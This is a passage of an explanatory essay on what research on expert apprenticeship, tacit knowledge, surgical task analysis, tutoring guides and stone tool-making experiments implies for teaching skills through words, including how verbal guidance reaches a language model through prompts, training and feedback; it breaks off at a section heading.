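# What research on expert apprenticeship implies for training AI on verbal guidance

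## What do verbal guidance, hidden structure and apprenticeship mean?

Apprenticeship is learning a skill by working beside someone who already has it. The apprentice watches the expert, tries the work, and gets less help as their skill grows. Much of that help is verbal guidance, which is anything an expert says or writes to help a learner do a task. Experts name the parts of a job, explain why they do things in a certain order, think aloud, review finished work and correct mistakes. Psychologists and education researchers have studied such talk for decades. AI developers can now train a model on examples of good work with or without explanations, so they also need to know what the explanations add.

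### One demonstration, two rules

The National Research Council's *Modeling Expertise* (1991) gives an example from equipment repair. A trainee faces an instrument panel with three symptoms: a warning light flashes, a dial reads "off", and the sound system gives a warning tone. An expert arrives, checks the power supply, swaps a circuit board and resets a gauge. The trainee has seen everything the expert did but may still have learned the wrong thing.

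The trainee could learn three separate rules, which are to check the power when the light flashes, replace the board when the dial reads "off" and do a reset when the tone sounds. Or the trainee could learn a single rule, to do all three things when all three symptoms appear together. Both versions predict what the expert did, so the demonstration gives the trainee no reason to prefer either. Suppose that on the next job the light flashes and the dial reads "off", but the third symptom is an overheating alarm. A trainee who learned separate rules checks the power, replaces the board and looks up how to respond to the alarm. One who learned the joint rule sees a different pattern, which may need a different repair from the start.

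The expert could settle this in one sentence: "Don't treat those one at a time, it's the three together that matter." The council's chapter adds the possibility that the expert recognised the symptoms as signs of a particular type of fault and applied the usual cure for that type. That category would then determine what the expert did, though it appears neither on the panel nor in the expert's movements. Hidden structure means the goals, causes, categories or principles that produce an expert's actions and that the actions alone do not reveal.

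Whether structure is hidden depends on what the learner has seen. A second demonstration, on the panel with the overheating alarm, could have distinguished the two rules without any explanation. Verbal guidance has its clearest advantage when cases that distinguish the possible rules are rare or impractical to wait for. But it requires an expert who can state the structure, and much expert skill is tacit knowledge, which people use but cannot fully state.

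### The six methods of cognitive apprenticeship

A tailor's apprentice can watch the master cut cloth, and both can see when a collar is badly set. But the thinking involved in reading, writing and mathematics is not visible. A student cannot see how the teacher arrives at a good summary, and the teacher cannot see where the student's attempt went wrong. *Cognitive Apprenticeship* (Collins, Brown and Newman, 1987) proposed adapting craft methods to these subjects by having experts make their thinking visible. Much of its description of craft learning comes from the anthropologist Jean Lave's account of a tailoring shop in West Africa.

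Their proposal has six methods, which the faulty panel can illustrate. In modelling, the expert does the task and says aloud the thinking that is normally silent, so the technician works through a fault while telling the trainee what each symptom suggests. In coaching, the trainee does the work while the technician watches and gives hints and reminders. Scaffolding is support that lets learners finish a job they could not yet manage alone. The technician might hand over a card of common symptom patterns, or swap the board and leave the diagnosis to the trainee. In fading, which is part of scaffolding, the technician gradually withdraws that support until the trainee works without the card.

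The remaining methods shift the effort to the trainee. In articulation, the technician gets the trainee to explain their reasoning, for instance by asking why they reset the gauge before checking the power. In reflection, the trainee compares a recording of their own repair with the technician's handling of the same fault. In exploration, the last method, the technician stops assigning faults and the trainee looks for problems worth solving, such as working out which faults produce identical readings.

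Collins and colleagues also departed from craft practice in two ways that bear on hidden structure. They wanted teachers to choose tasks for their teaching value, whereas a workshop has to take whatever orders come in. They wanted teachers to state the abstract principle behind a technique whenever it appeared in a new setting, so that students could use it elsewhere. One of their models was the mathematician Alan Schoenfeld's college course in problem solving. Schoenfeld first gave students problems that could all be solved with a new technique, then mixed in problems where it did not apply, because students had to learn when to use it as well as how. The repair trainee had the same difficulty, and here the choice of examples conveys part of what a sentence could.

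### What was evidence and what was design

Collins and colleagues designed the six methods from features they saw in Lave's study of tailors and in three existing teaching programmes. Their evidence comes from those programmes, and they report no experiment that adds or removes one method while holding the others fixed.

The best known is reciprocal teaching, a method for seventh-grade students who could read the words on a page but understood little of the text. Teacher and students take turns leading a discussion of a passage by asking a question about it, summarising it, clearing up difficulties and predicting what comes next. Palincsar and Brown (1984), in *Reciprocal Teaching of Comprehension-Fostering and Comprehension-Monitoring Activities*, found that it produced larger and more lasting gains than a second intervention modelled on ordinary classroom practice. Collins and colleagues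 cite a pilot in which poor readers went from 15% to 85% on comprehension tests after about twenty sessions, and still scored 60% six months later. Pairs of students rose from about 20% to 60%, and classroom groups from about 40% to 75%. *Cognitive Apprenticeship*, a 1991 version that Collins and Brown wrote with Ann Holum for the American Federation of Teachers' magazine, describes what appear to be the same studies but gives 30% to 80% for the pairs and 40% to 80% for the classroom groups.

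Later reviews found much smaller effects. *Reciprocal Teaching* (1994), a review in an education journal, found a median gain of 0.32 standard deviations on standardized tests across sixteen studies, enough to move an average student from the 50th percentile to about the 63rd. The What Works Clearinghouse's *Reciprocal Teaching* (2010), a review from the US Department of Education, applied stricter entry rules. Only six of 164 studies met its standards, covering 316 students in total, and the 1984 original was not among them. One study showed a statistically significant benefit, two showed benefits of some size that were not statistically significant, two were indeterminate, and one had a negative result. The average gain was 6 percentile points. One of the six, a Canadian trial, found statistically significant gains on daily questions and retellings. Its standardized test results are harder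 to interpret, because the review lists no statistically significant effect in either grade, while the title of the trial's own paper refers to an improvement in standardized reading comprehension.

The other two programmes have had less scrutiny of this kind. Marlene Scardamalia and Carl Bereiter gave schoolchildren cue cards with prompts for planning and revising essays. The revision prompts, together with modelling and joint discussion of how the children wrote, produced a tenfold rise in revisions that changed an idea. Schoenfeld found that students who learned his problem-solving techniques solved more problems.

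Even taking these results at face value, we can learn little from them about the effect of talk itself. A student in reciprocal teaching hears the teacher's questions, receives corrections, practises for weeks and judges other students' attempts, and any of these could account for the gain. The National Research Council wrote in 1991 that it was unclear whether modelling contributed more than scaffolding and coaching, and that the benefit probably came from their interaction.

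In *Cognitive apprenticeship*, a set of working notes on learning, Matuschak finds the case studies mostly unconvincing. He makes an exception for Schoenfeld, who let students watch him attack problems he did not already know how to solve. Matuschak also thinks the phrase had mostly dropped out of the literature by the end of the 1990s, which is wrong at least for computing. *A Review of Cognitive Apprenticeship Methods in Computing Education Research* (Shah and Soosai Raj, 2024) found 143 papers that refer to it, most of them later than that. But 77 mention the theory only as background. Seventeen tested a course or tool built on it, and three of those used all six methods. The tests report better pass rates and more enthusiasm, but again for whole packages. In *The Cognitive Apprenticeship Model in Educational Practice* (2008), Dennen and Burner had likewise judged the results positive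 overall and the research fragmented, with few studies referring to one another. Cognitive apprenticeship is therefore useful mainly as a description of what good teachers do. Learning what a particular kind of sentence contributes requires experiments that change only that sentence and keep the rest of the lesson the same.

### Six kinds of verbal guidance

Such experiments need finer categories of talk than "modelling" and "coaching", since either can include almost anything a teacher might say. The table below groups talk by what it gives the learner. The examples in the right-hand column come from Collins and colleagues.

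| Kind | At the instrument panel | In a classroom |
|---|---|---|
| Label: a name for a category or a part of the task | "That's a board fault." | Headings on the writing cards, such as "improve" and "elaborate" |
| Rule: what to do under which conditions | "If all three symptoms show, swap the board as well." | If a series problem contains a whole-number parameter, try 1, 2, 3 and 4 and look for a pattern |
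| Reason: why an action or rule is right | "One bad board can set off all three." | Spend little time on a first introduction, because the plan of the text will change |
| Think-aloud narration: the expert's thoughts during the work | "Dial's off. Could be the supply, so I'll look there first." | A teacher plans an essay about rock stars, of whom she knows almost nothing |
| Commentary on finished moves: a judgement or explanation afterwards | "The supply check ruled out the easy answer." | Schoenfeld goes back over a solved problem and picks out the decisions that mattered |
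| Correction: a response to the learner's own error | "You reset the gauge too soon." | "Not quite", followed by a better opening for the student's question |

One remark can belong to two kinds, as when a correction includes its reason. Guidance can accompany a live performance or a worked example, which is a problem shown with its solution steps for study. The distinction between narration and reasons causes the most trouble, because an expert can report every step accurately without explaining why they chose it over others.

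Schoenfeld's own lesson shows the gap. He asks how the roots of a polynomial P(x) relate to the roots of Q(x), which has the same coefficients in reverse order. (A root is a value of x that makes the polynomial zero.) Thinking aloud, he writes out the general formula for quadratics, gets two expressions with the same numerator, and drops them with the remark "I don't really see anything that I can push or that'll generalize." He then tries an easier example, x² + 5x + 6, which has roots −2 and −3. Its reverse, 6x² + 5x + 1, has the reciprocal roots, −1/2 and −1/3. After a few more cases, he proves that this holds for any nonzero root r of a polynomial of degree n. Q(1/r) equals P(r)/rⁿ, and since P(r) is zero, so is Q(1/r).

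A student who listens to this learns the strategy of trying simple cases and looking for a pattern. Schoenfeld even explains that he picks polynomials he can factor because their roots are easy to track. But the National Research Council pointed out that he does not explain how he knew the first formula was a dead end. To a novice, two expressions with the same numerator might look like the pattern to pursue. *"Cognitive Apprenticeship" Revisited* (Kirschner and Hendrick, 2020) asks experts to say what they are thinking and also why they act as they do, which is harder.

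### How words reach a language model

A trainee who hears "it's the three together that matter" can act on the sentence at once and still remember it next week. In a language model, one of these effects can happen without the other. A language model is a program that takes a text and computes a probability for each possible next token (a word or a piece of one). It writes by choosing a token, adding it to the text and repeating the calculation. The probabilities depend on the text so far and on the model's weights, which are the numbers, often billions of them, that training has set. Guidance can enter through the text or through the weights.

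The first route is the prompt, the text that a user or developer supplies when the model runs. An explanation placed there changes the probabilities of what the model writes next but not its weights, so it has no effect on a new conversation that leaves it out. In *From Answer Givers to Design Mentors*, Ahn, Bach and colleagues (2026) used this route to make a chatbot teach people. They wrote the six methods of cognitive apprenticeship into its instructions, so that it would ask about a designer's goals and offer hints before it proposed a solution. Twenty-four people who work with data visualisation tried this version and an ordinary one. The instructed version drew out more reasoning about design, though some participants preferred direct answers when they were evaluating their charts.

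Words can also serve as text for a model to imitate. In pretraining, the long first stage of training, the training program works through an enormous body of text. At each position it computes a penalty of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next, and adjusts the model's weights slightly to reduce that penalty. Fine-tuning is further training on a chosen set of examples, often with the same penalty. In both cases, the changes to the weights persist after the text is gone.

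The penalty falls when the model gets better at predicting an explanation, even if it doesn't get better at acting on it. For example, fine-tuning on a thousand repair records that each end with a technician's reason will make the model better at writing such reasons, but only a test can show whether it also chooses different repairs. The order of the text also matters, because the model conditions on a reason when predicting the repair only if the reason comes first. A reason that comes after the repair can influence the choice only through the weights, which the model uses for both predictions.

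Models can write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Since each new token depends on the text so far, this reasoning can influence the answer much as a prompt would. Distillation, or training one model on the outputs of another system, can train guidance from a prompt into a model's weights. For example, a developer could put the technician's explanation in one model's prompt, collect the repairs it proposes, and train a second model on those repairs without showing it the explanation.

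The third route is feedback. In reinforcement learning, a model tries a task, a person or a program scores the attempt, and training makes high-scoring attempts more probable and low-scoring ones less so. In the simplest version, each adjustment is proportional to the score. A person or another model must turn a verbal comment into a number before this calculation can use it. "Right repair, but you treated the symptoms separately" might become 0.7 out of 1, and the number does not show why the attempt lost 0.3. A developer who wants to keep the content can put the comment in the prompt, let the model try again, and fine-tune it on the improved attempt, so that the correction reaches the weights through an example the model imitates.

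## How much of their skill can experts put into words?

Experts can pass on in words only what they can express and think to mention. The philosopher Michael Polanyi wrote in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) that "we can know more than we can tell", and much later work on tacit knowledge starts from that line. In one of his examples, a person hammering a nail watches the hammer hit it and also feels the handle press against their palm. They use that feeling to guide the next blow without attending to it, and would struggle to describe it. Mondaca (2023) explains in *La máquina de hacer pan*, a philosophical study of craft skill, that Polanyi thought all explicit knowledge rests on tacit knowledge. A book on the theory of cars can't replace a driver's skill, and someone with no practical grasp of driving couldn't apply the book.

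### Unsaid or unsayable

Polanyi's line leaves open whether experts cannot tell us the rest or simply don't. The sociologist Harry Collins (not the Collins who proposed cognitive apprenticeship) separates the two. He uses the term "relational tacit knowledge" for knowledge that stays unsaid because of how people relate to one another. For example, an expert may guard a trade secret, assume that the learner already knows something, or not realise that one of their own habits matters. Such knowledge can become explicit when the social arrangements change, though this may take a lot of work. Commoncog, a website about business expertise, notes that researchers who study experts often need weeks or months to put the expertise into words.

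Other knowledge stays tacit whatever the arrangements. Some of it is bodily. A physicist can write down a formula for steering a bicycle so that it stays upright, but a rider could not do the calculation fast enough to use it. Some of it is shared by a society. A cyclist in city traffic has to know what the local drivers will tolerate, and people learn that by living among others who know it. On Mondaca's reading, Collins thinks people acquire such knowledge by talking with practitioners, even though no list of statements contains it. If so, an apprentice can learn things from workshop conversation that nobody there could have spelled out.

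A teacher who finds a gap in an expert's account therefore needs to know what kind of gap it is. Better questions can draw out relational knowledge, but the learner has to get the rest from practice or from spending time with people who have the skill.

### The bread-making machine

A well-known test case comes from the Japanese company Matsushita Electric, which was developing a home breadmaker in the 1980s. Its prototypes made poor bread. According to Ikujiro Nonaka and Hirotaka Takeuchi's *The Knowledge-Creating Company* (1995), a celebrated baker at an Osaka hotel could not tell the developers what they needed to know, so one of them, Ikuko Tanaka, became his apprentice. She noticed that he twisted the dough as well as stretching it. She described the movement to the engineers as a "twisting stretch", and after a year of trial and error they had a machine that reproduced it. Nonaka and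 Takeuchi concluded that the baker's tacit knowledge had become explicit, and that the machine and its manual now contained it.

On this account, the twist was relational knowledge. Two words were enough to convey it once someone had noticed it, though it was the apprentice, not the baker, who found them.

Collins and Ribeiro (2007), in *The bread-making machine*, tested the claim by making bread by hand and with a breadmaker and comparing the actions involved. Some actions can be done the same way every time, and a machine can copy those. Others have to change with the circumstances, so a description of one performance won't fit the next. Collins and Ribeiro found that the breadmaker imitates only a few of the repeatable actions. The rest of its success depends on people doing things a master baker would not need help with, such as choosing and measuring the flour and judging the loaf. They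 call the breadmaker a "social prosthesis" because it works only where people make up for what it lacks.

The twist may not have been what solved the problem. In *Conceptualizing knowledge creation*, Gourlay points out that Nonaka and Takeuchi describe the problem in one place as the taste of the bread and in another as the kneading. He argues that taste depends on the ingredients, how the dough matures and the baking, and that the team changed many other things that year, so one of those changes may have fixed it. If kneading was the problem, copying the baker's hands may well have helped. But even then, the engineers designed a new way to make bread, much as the inventors of aircraft had to stop imitating birds.

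Despite these objections, an observer may still notice parts of a skill that the expert hasn't put into words. Tanaka may have seen something in the baker's movements that the baker had never mentioned, and a short phrase let other people work on it. The National Research Council made a similar point about tennis: a student may get a more accurate picture of the serve from watching how far back the teacher reaches than from the teacher's own analysis.

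### Which verbal reports can be trusted?

Experts who give a reason for a decision may be wrong about why they made it. In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson collected experiments in which something the researchers controlled changed people's behaviour, but the people attributed it to something else. In one, shoppers compared several identical pairs of stockings. They tended to choose the pair on the far right, but said they chose it for its quality and denied that its position had influenced them. Nisbett and Wilson argued that people explaining their own behaviour often pick a cause that sounds plausible, as an outside observer would. An expert's reason could likewise be a plausible theory of why experts make such decisions, rather than a report of how the expert made this one.

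Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon replied in *Verbal Reports as Data* (1980) that how well people can report their thinking depends on what they are asked to report and when. People who say their thoughts aloud as they work are reporting what is already in their attention. If they are asked afterwards why they did something, they may need information that was never in their attention, and then they have to guess. On this view, the shoppers' answers are not evidence against thinking aloud.

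A later meta-analysis by Mark Fox, Ericsson and Ryan Best, *Do Procedures for Verbal Reporting of Thinking Have to Be Reactive?* (2011), pooled experiments that compared people who spoke while they worked with people who worked in silence. Plain thinking aloud made people slower but left their accuracy about the same. Instructions to describe or explain what they were doing changed their accuracy, usually for the better, a benefit also studied in research on self-explanation. People who explain are therefore doing the task somewhat differently from people who don't, and their explanations describe the altered version.

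Thinking aloud gives a more faithful record of an expert's thoughts than giving reasons does, but it can leave out what a novice needs. Schoenfeld's remark about the formula that wouldn't generalise was probably an accurate report of his thoughts. A reason would have helped his students more, but he might have had to construct one. Thinking aloud also misses whatever an expert has practised until it no longer needs attention, and in a skilled trade that can be a lot.

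### What surgeons leave out when they teach

Cognitive task analysis is a family of structured interviewing methods for getting experts to describe the decisions behind a skill. In *The Effectiveness of a Cognitive Task Analysis Informed Curriculum to Increase Self-Efficacy*, Campbell, Tirapelle and colleagues (2011) used it on the open cricothyrotomy, an emergency operation in which a surgeon cuts through a membrane at the front of the neck and puts in a breathing tube. They interviewed six trauma surgeons separately about the goal, the equipment, when to operate and when not to, every action, and every decision, including the conditions for choosing each alternative. Each surgeon reviewed the write-up of their own interview, then all six reviewed a merged version.

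*The use of cognitive task analysis to reveal the instructional limitations* (2014) measures how much of the same operation surgeons mention when nobody prompts them. Researchers at the University of Southern California filmed three surgeons teaching it and interviewed them afterwards. The researchers also interviewed three other surgeons and drew up a reference list of 46 items. On average, the lessons left out 10 of the 14 items of clinical knowledge, 14 of the 27 actions and 3.6 of the 5 decisions. The surgeons explained how to carry out an average of only 3.6 of the 27 actions.

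When the surgeons described the operation freely, they covered 20 of the 46 steps, and the interviewer's questions brought the total to 31. So a large part of what they had left out was relational knowledge in Collins's sense, which they could state as soon as somebody asked. The list of steps came from interviews, so presumably at least one surgeon had stated each of the 15 still missing. This is a good reason to interview several experts. It also means that the study can't count knowledge that no surgeon can state, because such knowledge never got onto the list.

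The omissions may matter less for actions than for decisions. The researchers compared the list with transcripts, so a surgeon who silently showed a step got no credit for it, though a trainee in the room could have seen it. When a surgeon doesn't explain a decision, the trainee sees only the option the surgeon chose. The exact percentages are not very reliable, because they come from only three surgeons and five decisions.

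Campbell and colleagues tested whether putting the missing steps back helps learners. They randomly assigned 26 medical students and surgical residents to two versions of a lesson, both with a lecture, a demonstration on a model, and guided practice with feedback. Twelve trainees got slides, a script and a practice aid built from the interviews, and the other fourteen got the usual material. Surgeons who did not know which group each trainee was in then rated their performance operating on a model. The interview-based group averaged 17.75 out of 19 and the other group 15.14, a statistically significant difference. The interview-based group was also more confident, at 126 against 111 on a 140-point scale. The groups did not differ significantly on a written knowledge test.

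Two weaknesses in the trial favoured the interview-based lesson. Each group had a different instructor, and the one who taught this lesson was among the surgeons interviewed. The scoring checklist also came from those interviews, so the group that received the lesson had in effect been taught what it would be scored on.

Other trials had similar results. *An Opportunity for Cognitive Task Analysis in Neonatal Resuscitation*, a review, cites a meta-analysis in which training based on such interviews had an average advantage of 0.87 standard deviations. That would put the average trainee ahead of about 81% of those who had the comparison training. But course designers who work from interviews may also present their material differently, which could explain some of the benefit. *A Case Study of Instruction from Experts* tried to separate the effects of content and presentation by analysing the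 lessons from both arms of an experiment that was still running. The more specific content from the interviews accounted for more of the difference than whether it was presented as procedures or concepts.

More specific instructions are not always better. In *The Curse of Expertise* (1999), Pamela Hinds found that the more expertise people had, the more they underestimated how long a task would take a novice. In *Bothered by Abstraction* (2001), Hinds, Michael Patterson and Jeffrey Pfeffer had experts and beginners write instructions for wiring an electronic circuit. The experts' instructions contained more abstract statements and fewer concrete ones. Novices who followed the beginners' instructions did better on that circuit, but novices taught by experts did better on a different task of the same general type. The experts' abstract statements seem to have taught something about circuits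 that carried over to the second task, and a course designer who replaced them all with precise steps could lose that benefit.

### A guide inferred from what tutors do

Tanaka learned about the twist by watching, and a language model can now do something similar with written records. In *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves*, Cho, Funk and colleagues (2026) compared two guides to replying to a child who has just made a mistake in mathematics. One was drawn from interviews with experts, and a model inferred the other from the experts' behaviour.

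They used a collection of 700 online tutoring conversations with children in the first to fifth grades. Each excerpt ends with a child's mistake, followed by a novice tutor's actual reply and the reply an expert teacher would have given. The researchers who assembled the collection had also interviewed four expert tutors using cognitive task analysis and turned the results into a three-step guide. The tutor first identifies the type of error (such as a guess or carelessness), then chooses a strategy from a list, and finally picks the intention behind it from another list.

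Cho and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-4o write the competing guides. For the main one, they gave it 320 of the conversations, with both the novice's and the expert's replies, and asked it to extract how expert teachers think. The result has eight steps, including "Acknowledge the Student's Effort" and "Encourage Re-attempt". They also had it write a second guide without giving it any conversations, and a third guide based on the conversations but limited to three steps, like the experts' own.

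They then recruited 500 people online who had never tutored mathematics, 100 for each guide and 100 with no guide, and kept 456 after excluding those who failed an attention check or ignored the instructions. Everyone saw the same three example conversations with expert replies. Those with a guide also saw how two of its steps applied to each example. All participants then wrote replies to five new mistakes. GPT-4o scored every reply from 0 to 10 for caring and for usefulness, which meant leading the child to find the error without giving away the answer. The table shows the experts' average across the two scores minus the novices' average for the same mistakes, so a smaller number means the novices did better.

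| Guide given to the novices | Steps | Gap to experts | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.843 | 0.126 to 1.561 |
| GPT-4o, without conversations | 9 | 0.482 | −0.242 to 1.207 |
| GPT-4o, from conversations, limited to three steps | 3 | 0.463 | −0.253 to 1.180 |
| Interviews with four expert tutors | 3 | 0.429 | −0.277 to 1.134 |
| GPT-4o, from conversations, free form | 8 | −0.088 | −0.784 to 0.607 |

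Novices with the eight-step guide scored about as well as the experts and significantly better than novices with any other guide. They scored 0.517 points higher than novices with the experts' guide. Cho and colleagues take this as support for Polanyi. In their view, the experts knew more than they had managed to say in the interviews, and the model recovered some of that knowledge from their actions.

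The breakdown of the scores makes that reading less convincing. Most of the eight-step guide's advantage over the experts' guide was in caring, where the difference was 0.818 points, and there was no significant difference in usefulness. Under the eight-step guide, the tutor begins by acknowledging the child's effort and ends with encouragement, and around 60% of the replies written with it opened with something like "Great job" or "Good try". The interviewed tutors had put this knowledge into words too, since their guide includes both "Encourage the student" and "Motivate the student". But these were two options in long lists, and the guide didn't show a novice how often to use them.

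The format of the guides probably also mattered. The experts' guide is a set of menus, while the eight-step guide is a list of instructions that a novice can follow in order. When GPT-4o had to fit what it learned from the conversations into three steps, its guide did no better than the experts'. Nobody tested an eight-step list of instructions written by the experts. The novices also saw only one version of each of the four guides, and a different draft of any of them might have done better or worse.

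A further worry is that GPT-4o helped score the replies and also wrote the winning guide. Cho and colleagues checked its scores against those of eight people with tutoring experience, who rated a sample of 40 replies. The two sets of ratings ranked the replies similarly overall, with a rank correlation of 0.71, where 1 would be perfect agreement. The correlation was 0.79 for caring but only 0.54 for usefulness, which is the better measure of whether a novice has learned to diagnose a mistake. The pattern of results was the same when a model from another company, xAI's Grok 4 Fast, did the scoring.

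In a separate test, GPT-4o wrote the replies with each guide in its prompt, and the replies were also scored on how human they sounded. The eight-step approach again beat the experts' guide, by 0.246 points. But general advice on correcting students, which Cho and colleagues took from two universities' teaching pages, did about as well overall as the eight-step approach. The general advice scored higher for caring, though the difference was not statistically significant for one of the two pages. The guide inferred from conversations scored higher for usefulness than either page, by 0.40 and 0.60 points. Tips for teaching writing did worse, even after the researchers swapped in mathematical vocabulary. So the conversations seem to have taught the model something specific to mathematics tutoring, and when it could search all 420 conversations set aside for training, its guide beat the general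 advice overall too. The novices never tried the general advice, so we don't know whether it would have closed their gap just as well.

Two further checks suggest that the model was using the conversations. Guides inferred from one to three conversations gave unstable results, at or below the level of the experts' replies, while guides inferred from larger samples were consistently above it. Results also depended on the model. When Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, both from 2025, did the whole job, the inferred guides again outperformed the experts' guide. With Claude 3 Haiku, a weaker model from 2024, the experts' guide was better, and none of the inferred guides improved on having no guide.

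The conversations were unusually good material for this kind of inference. In hundreds of cases, the model could compare a novice's reply with an expert's reply to the same mistake, which helps to show what the expert does differently. A tutor's skill also consists largely of words, so a transcript captures most of it. Neither is true of a craft like jade carving. In *AI Expert Twin*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2026) are combining video of a master carver at work with interviews about it. They want an AI tutor to be able to tell a learner, for instance, that a change in the stone's resistance can mean a higher risk of fracture. They plan to have software help divide the recordings into episodes and suggest the concepts involved, and to have an expert check whether the notes match real practice. They have not yet tried the tutor with learners.

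## When do words add to a demonstration of a craft?

Surgery and jade carving are hard to study in a laboratory because beginners need months or years to become competent. Making a simple stone tool is much easier to study because a beginner can try it within minutes, researchers can weigh and measure every piece that comes off the stone, and a tutor can teach the same task with or without speech. Archaeologists and biologists have run several experiments of this kind, mostly to test whether toolmaking helped drive the evolution of language. Their results also bear on what words add to watching a demonstration.

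### What a toolmaker has to know

To make a sharp flake, a toolmaker holds a block of flint, called the core, and hits it with a rounded stone. The blow has to land near the edge of a surface called the platform, with enough force to split the stone. A flake rarely comes off cleanly unless the angle between the platform and the side of the core is less than 90 degrees. Ridges on the side of the core also help by carrying the force of the blow.

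Beginners can learn parts of stone toolmaking by watching. *Experimental evidence for the co-evolution of hominin tool-making teaching and language* (Morgan, Uomini and colleagues, 2015) suggests that beginners can see what kind of stones to choose, that one stone has to strike the other, and roughly how hard. But the strike is probably too fast for them to see exactly where it lands, or which edge and angle the toolmaker was aiming for. The angle is a good example of hidden structure because it is visible before every blow, but a beginner has no reason to look at it.

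### Adding one kind of help at a time

Morgan and colleagues randomly assigned 184 students to five conditions. Each student had five minutes to learn, with their own core and hammerstone, and then up to 20 minutes to make as many good flakes as possible from one core. They then became the next student's tutor, in chains of up to ten people. A trained experimenter tutored the first student. Each condition in the table below added something to what the previous one allowed. The figures are model estimates for the first student in a chain, and a usable flake is one that could serve as a cutting tool.

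| Condition | What it added | Total flake quality | Share of flakes that were usable | Chance of a usable flake per blow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse engineering | The tutor's finished flakes | 13.0 | 55% | 3% |
| Imitation | Watching the tutor work | 15.7 | 58% | 4% |
| Basic teaching | The tutor could slow down, turn to give a clear view and adjust the student's grip | 15.4 | 72% | 6% |
| Gestural teaching | Any gestures, including pointing | 19.8 | 72% | 7% |
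| Verbal teaching | Speech | 23.6 | 73% | 10% |

In Morgan and colleagues' stone tool-making experiment, watching the tutor was hardly better than looking at finished flakes. The share of usable flakes rose once the tutor could slow down and adjust the student's grip, and neither gestures nor speech raised it much further. Speech seems to have helped more in other ways, such as getting a usable flake from fewer blows. Morgan and colleagues found strong evidence that speech improved on gesture across all six measures taken together. However, Cataldo, Migliano and Vinicius (2018), in *Speech, stone tool-making and the evolution of language*, point out that the difference was not significant on any single measure.

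The benefits of teaching faded quickly, and by the fifth student in a chain, performance was about the same in every condition. Morgan and colleagues transcribed what the tutors who talked said, and found that later tutors said less and got more of it wrong. Information about the platform's edge lasted longer than information about the angle or the ridges. This may be partly because an edge is easier to point to than an angle, but tutors could have pointed to the ridges as well.

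Morgan and colleagues think that labels such as "platform angle" may explain the advantage of speech. A label draws the student's attention to something important and gives them a word to use when they teach someone else. Their experiment can't confirm this, because the talking tutors could also answer questions, encourage the student and correct mistakes. Knowledge of the angle was also among the first things to disappear along the chains, even though the angle had a name.

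### Speech without gesture

Since those tutors could point and demonstrate while they talked, the experiment doesn't show what speech alone can do. Cataldo and colleagues tested this with 71 students. One skilled tutor spent five minutes with each student, using only speech with 23 of them, only gestures with 27, and both with 11. The remaining 10 got no teaching. Everyone then had 20 minutes to make flakes.

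The students who got only speech did not make significantly better flakes than those who got no teaching. Their flake quality, a score that combines the length of the cutting edge with the flake's size and weight, averaged 2.1, against 1.7 without teaching. Gesture alone averaged 3.0, and gesture with speech averaged 3.8. Speech alone was also significantly worse than gesture on the other three measures, which were the number of usable flakes, their share of the total and the length of their cutting edges. When the students rated how well the teaching matched the way they learn best, speech alone averaged 2.3 out of 5, gesture 3.3 and the combination 4.0.

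Speech may well add something to gesture. Cataldo and colleagues conclude that gesture accounts for the benefit when people teach with both, but this claims more than their data support. The difference between 3.0 and 3.8 was not significant, but it amounts to about 0.7 standard deviations, and with groups of 27 and 11 an experiment would miss a real difference of that size about half the time. The finding that speech fails on its own is firmer, because the groups were larger and all four measures agree.

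The reason it failed is less clear, because the article does not state whether the tutor made any flakes in front of the speech-only students. If they saw no demonstration, they had to work out from a description what the platform was and what a good blow looked like.

### Learning the method and learning the movement

Students in these two experiments had only five minutes of teaching, and Morgan and colleagues accept that the differences might shrink with longer practice. In *The Role of Verbal Interaction During Experimental Bifacial Stone Tool Manufacture*, Putt, Woods and Franciscus (2014) gave 24 beginners five weekly one-hour sessions in making a biface, a large cutting tool with flakes removed from both sides. The instructor explained things aloud to 13 of them and helped the other 11 silently, by pointing, demonstrating and handling the stones.

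A specialist who knew nothing about the experiment rated the quality of the tools, and the groups did not differ significantly in quality, shape or symmetry. The silent group's flakes were more efficient, meaning larger for their weight. Putt and colleagues think the students who heard explanations tried to copy the instructor's way of preparing a platform before they had the skill for it. If so, the explanations did convey the method, but the students could not yet carry it out.

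An older experiment had a similar result. In 1997, Ohnuma and colleagues taught two groups of ten students to make Levallois flakes, which require the toolmaker to shape the core in advance. According to Putt and colleagues, the students practised for eight hours over two days, and the group that heard speech learned no faster than the group that did not. The speech group also started with an advantage because, as Cataldo and colleagues note, it was the only one with senior students who already knew about stone tools.

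Lombao, Guardiola and Mosquera (2017), in *Teaching to make stone tools*, measured the method separately from the movement. They taught 30 beginners a technique with a definite rule. After removing a flake, the toolmaker turns the core over and uses the scar as the platform for the next flake. Everyone worked on identical bricks, so differences in the stone could not affect the results. Ten people only watched the expert, ten could also communicate by gesture, and ten watched, listened and could ask questions. Each person first worked alongside the expert for five to fifteen minutes. Half an hour later, they worked on a second brick alone.

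| Teaching | Flakes that followed the rule, with the expert | Flakes that followed the rule, alone |
|---|---|---|
| Watching only | 6% | 2% |
| Gesture | 59% | 5% |
| Speech and watching | 80% | 53% |

The expert's own figure was 93%. Gesture got people to follow the rule while the expert was guiding them, but half an hour later they had almost stopped. Most of their blows that produced flakes now landed on the brick's original surface instead of on a scar. The people who had heard the rule kept using the scars.

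Speech made less difference to how well people could strike. Lombao and colleagues calculated the weight of material each person removed per blow. The average was 14.0 with speech and 10.4 with gesture, but the difference was not significant. People who only watched averaged 6.0, and the expert averaged 23.0.

This suggests why the experiments disagree. A beginner watching one blow cannot tell that it is aimed at the scar left by the last one, because the rule concerns the order of the blows. An expert can point at the scar and state the rule in a sentence that the beginner can remember. Accurate striking, however, still has to be learned through practice. Researchers who judge the finished flakes or tools are measuring understanding of the method and striking accuracy together, so a beginner's poor striking can hide a good grasp of the method.

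The groups are too small to settle the question. Three of the five experiments had between 10 and 13 people in each group, and Cataldo and colleagues had 11 in the group that got both speech and gesture. Morgan and colleagues had 34 to 38 people in each condition, but only six of them learned from a trained tutor, and the rest from other beginners. The drop from 59% to 5% is large enough to take seriously, though it comes from ten people.

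### Words about familiar things

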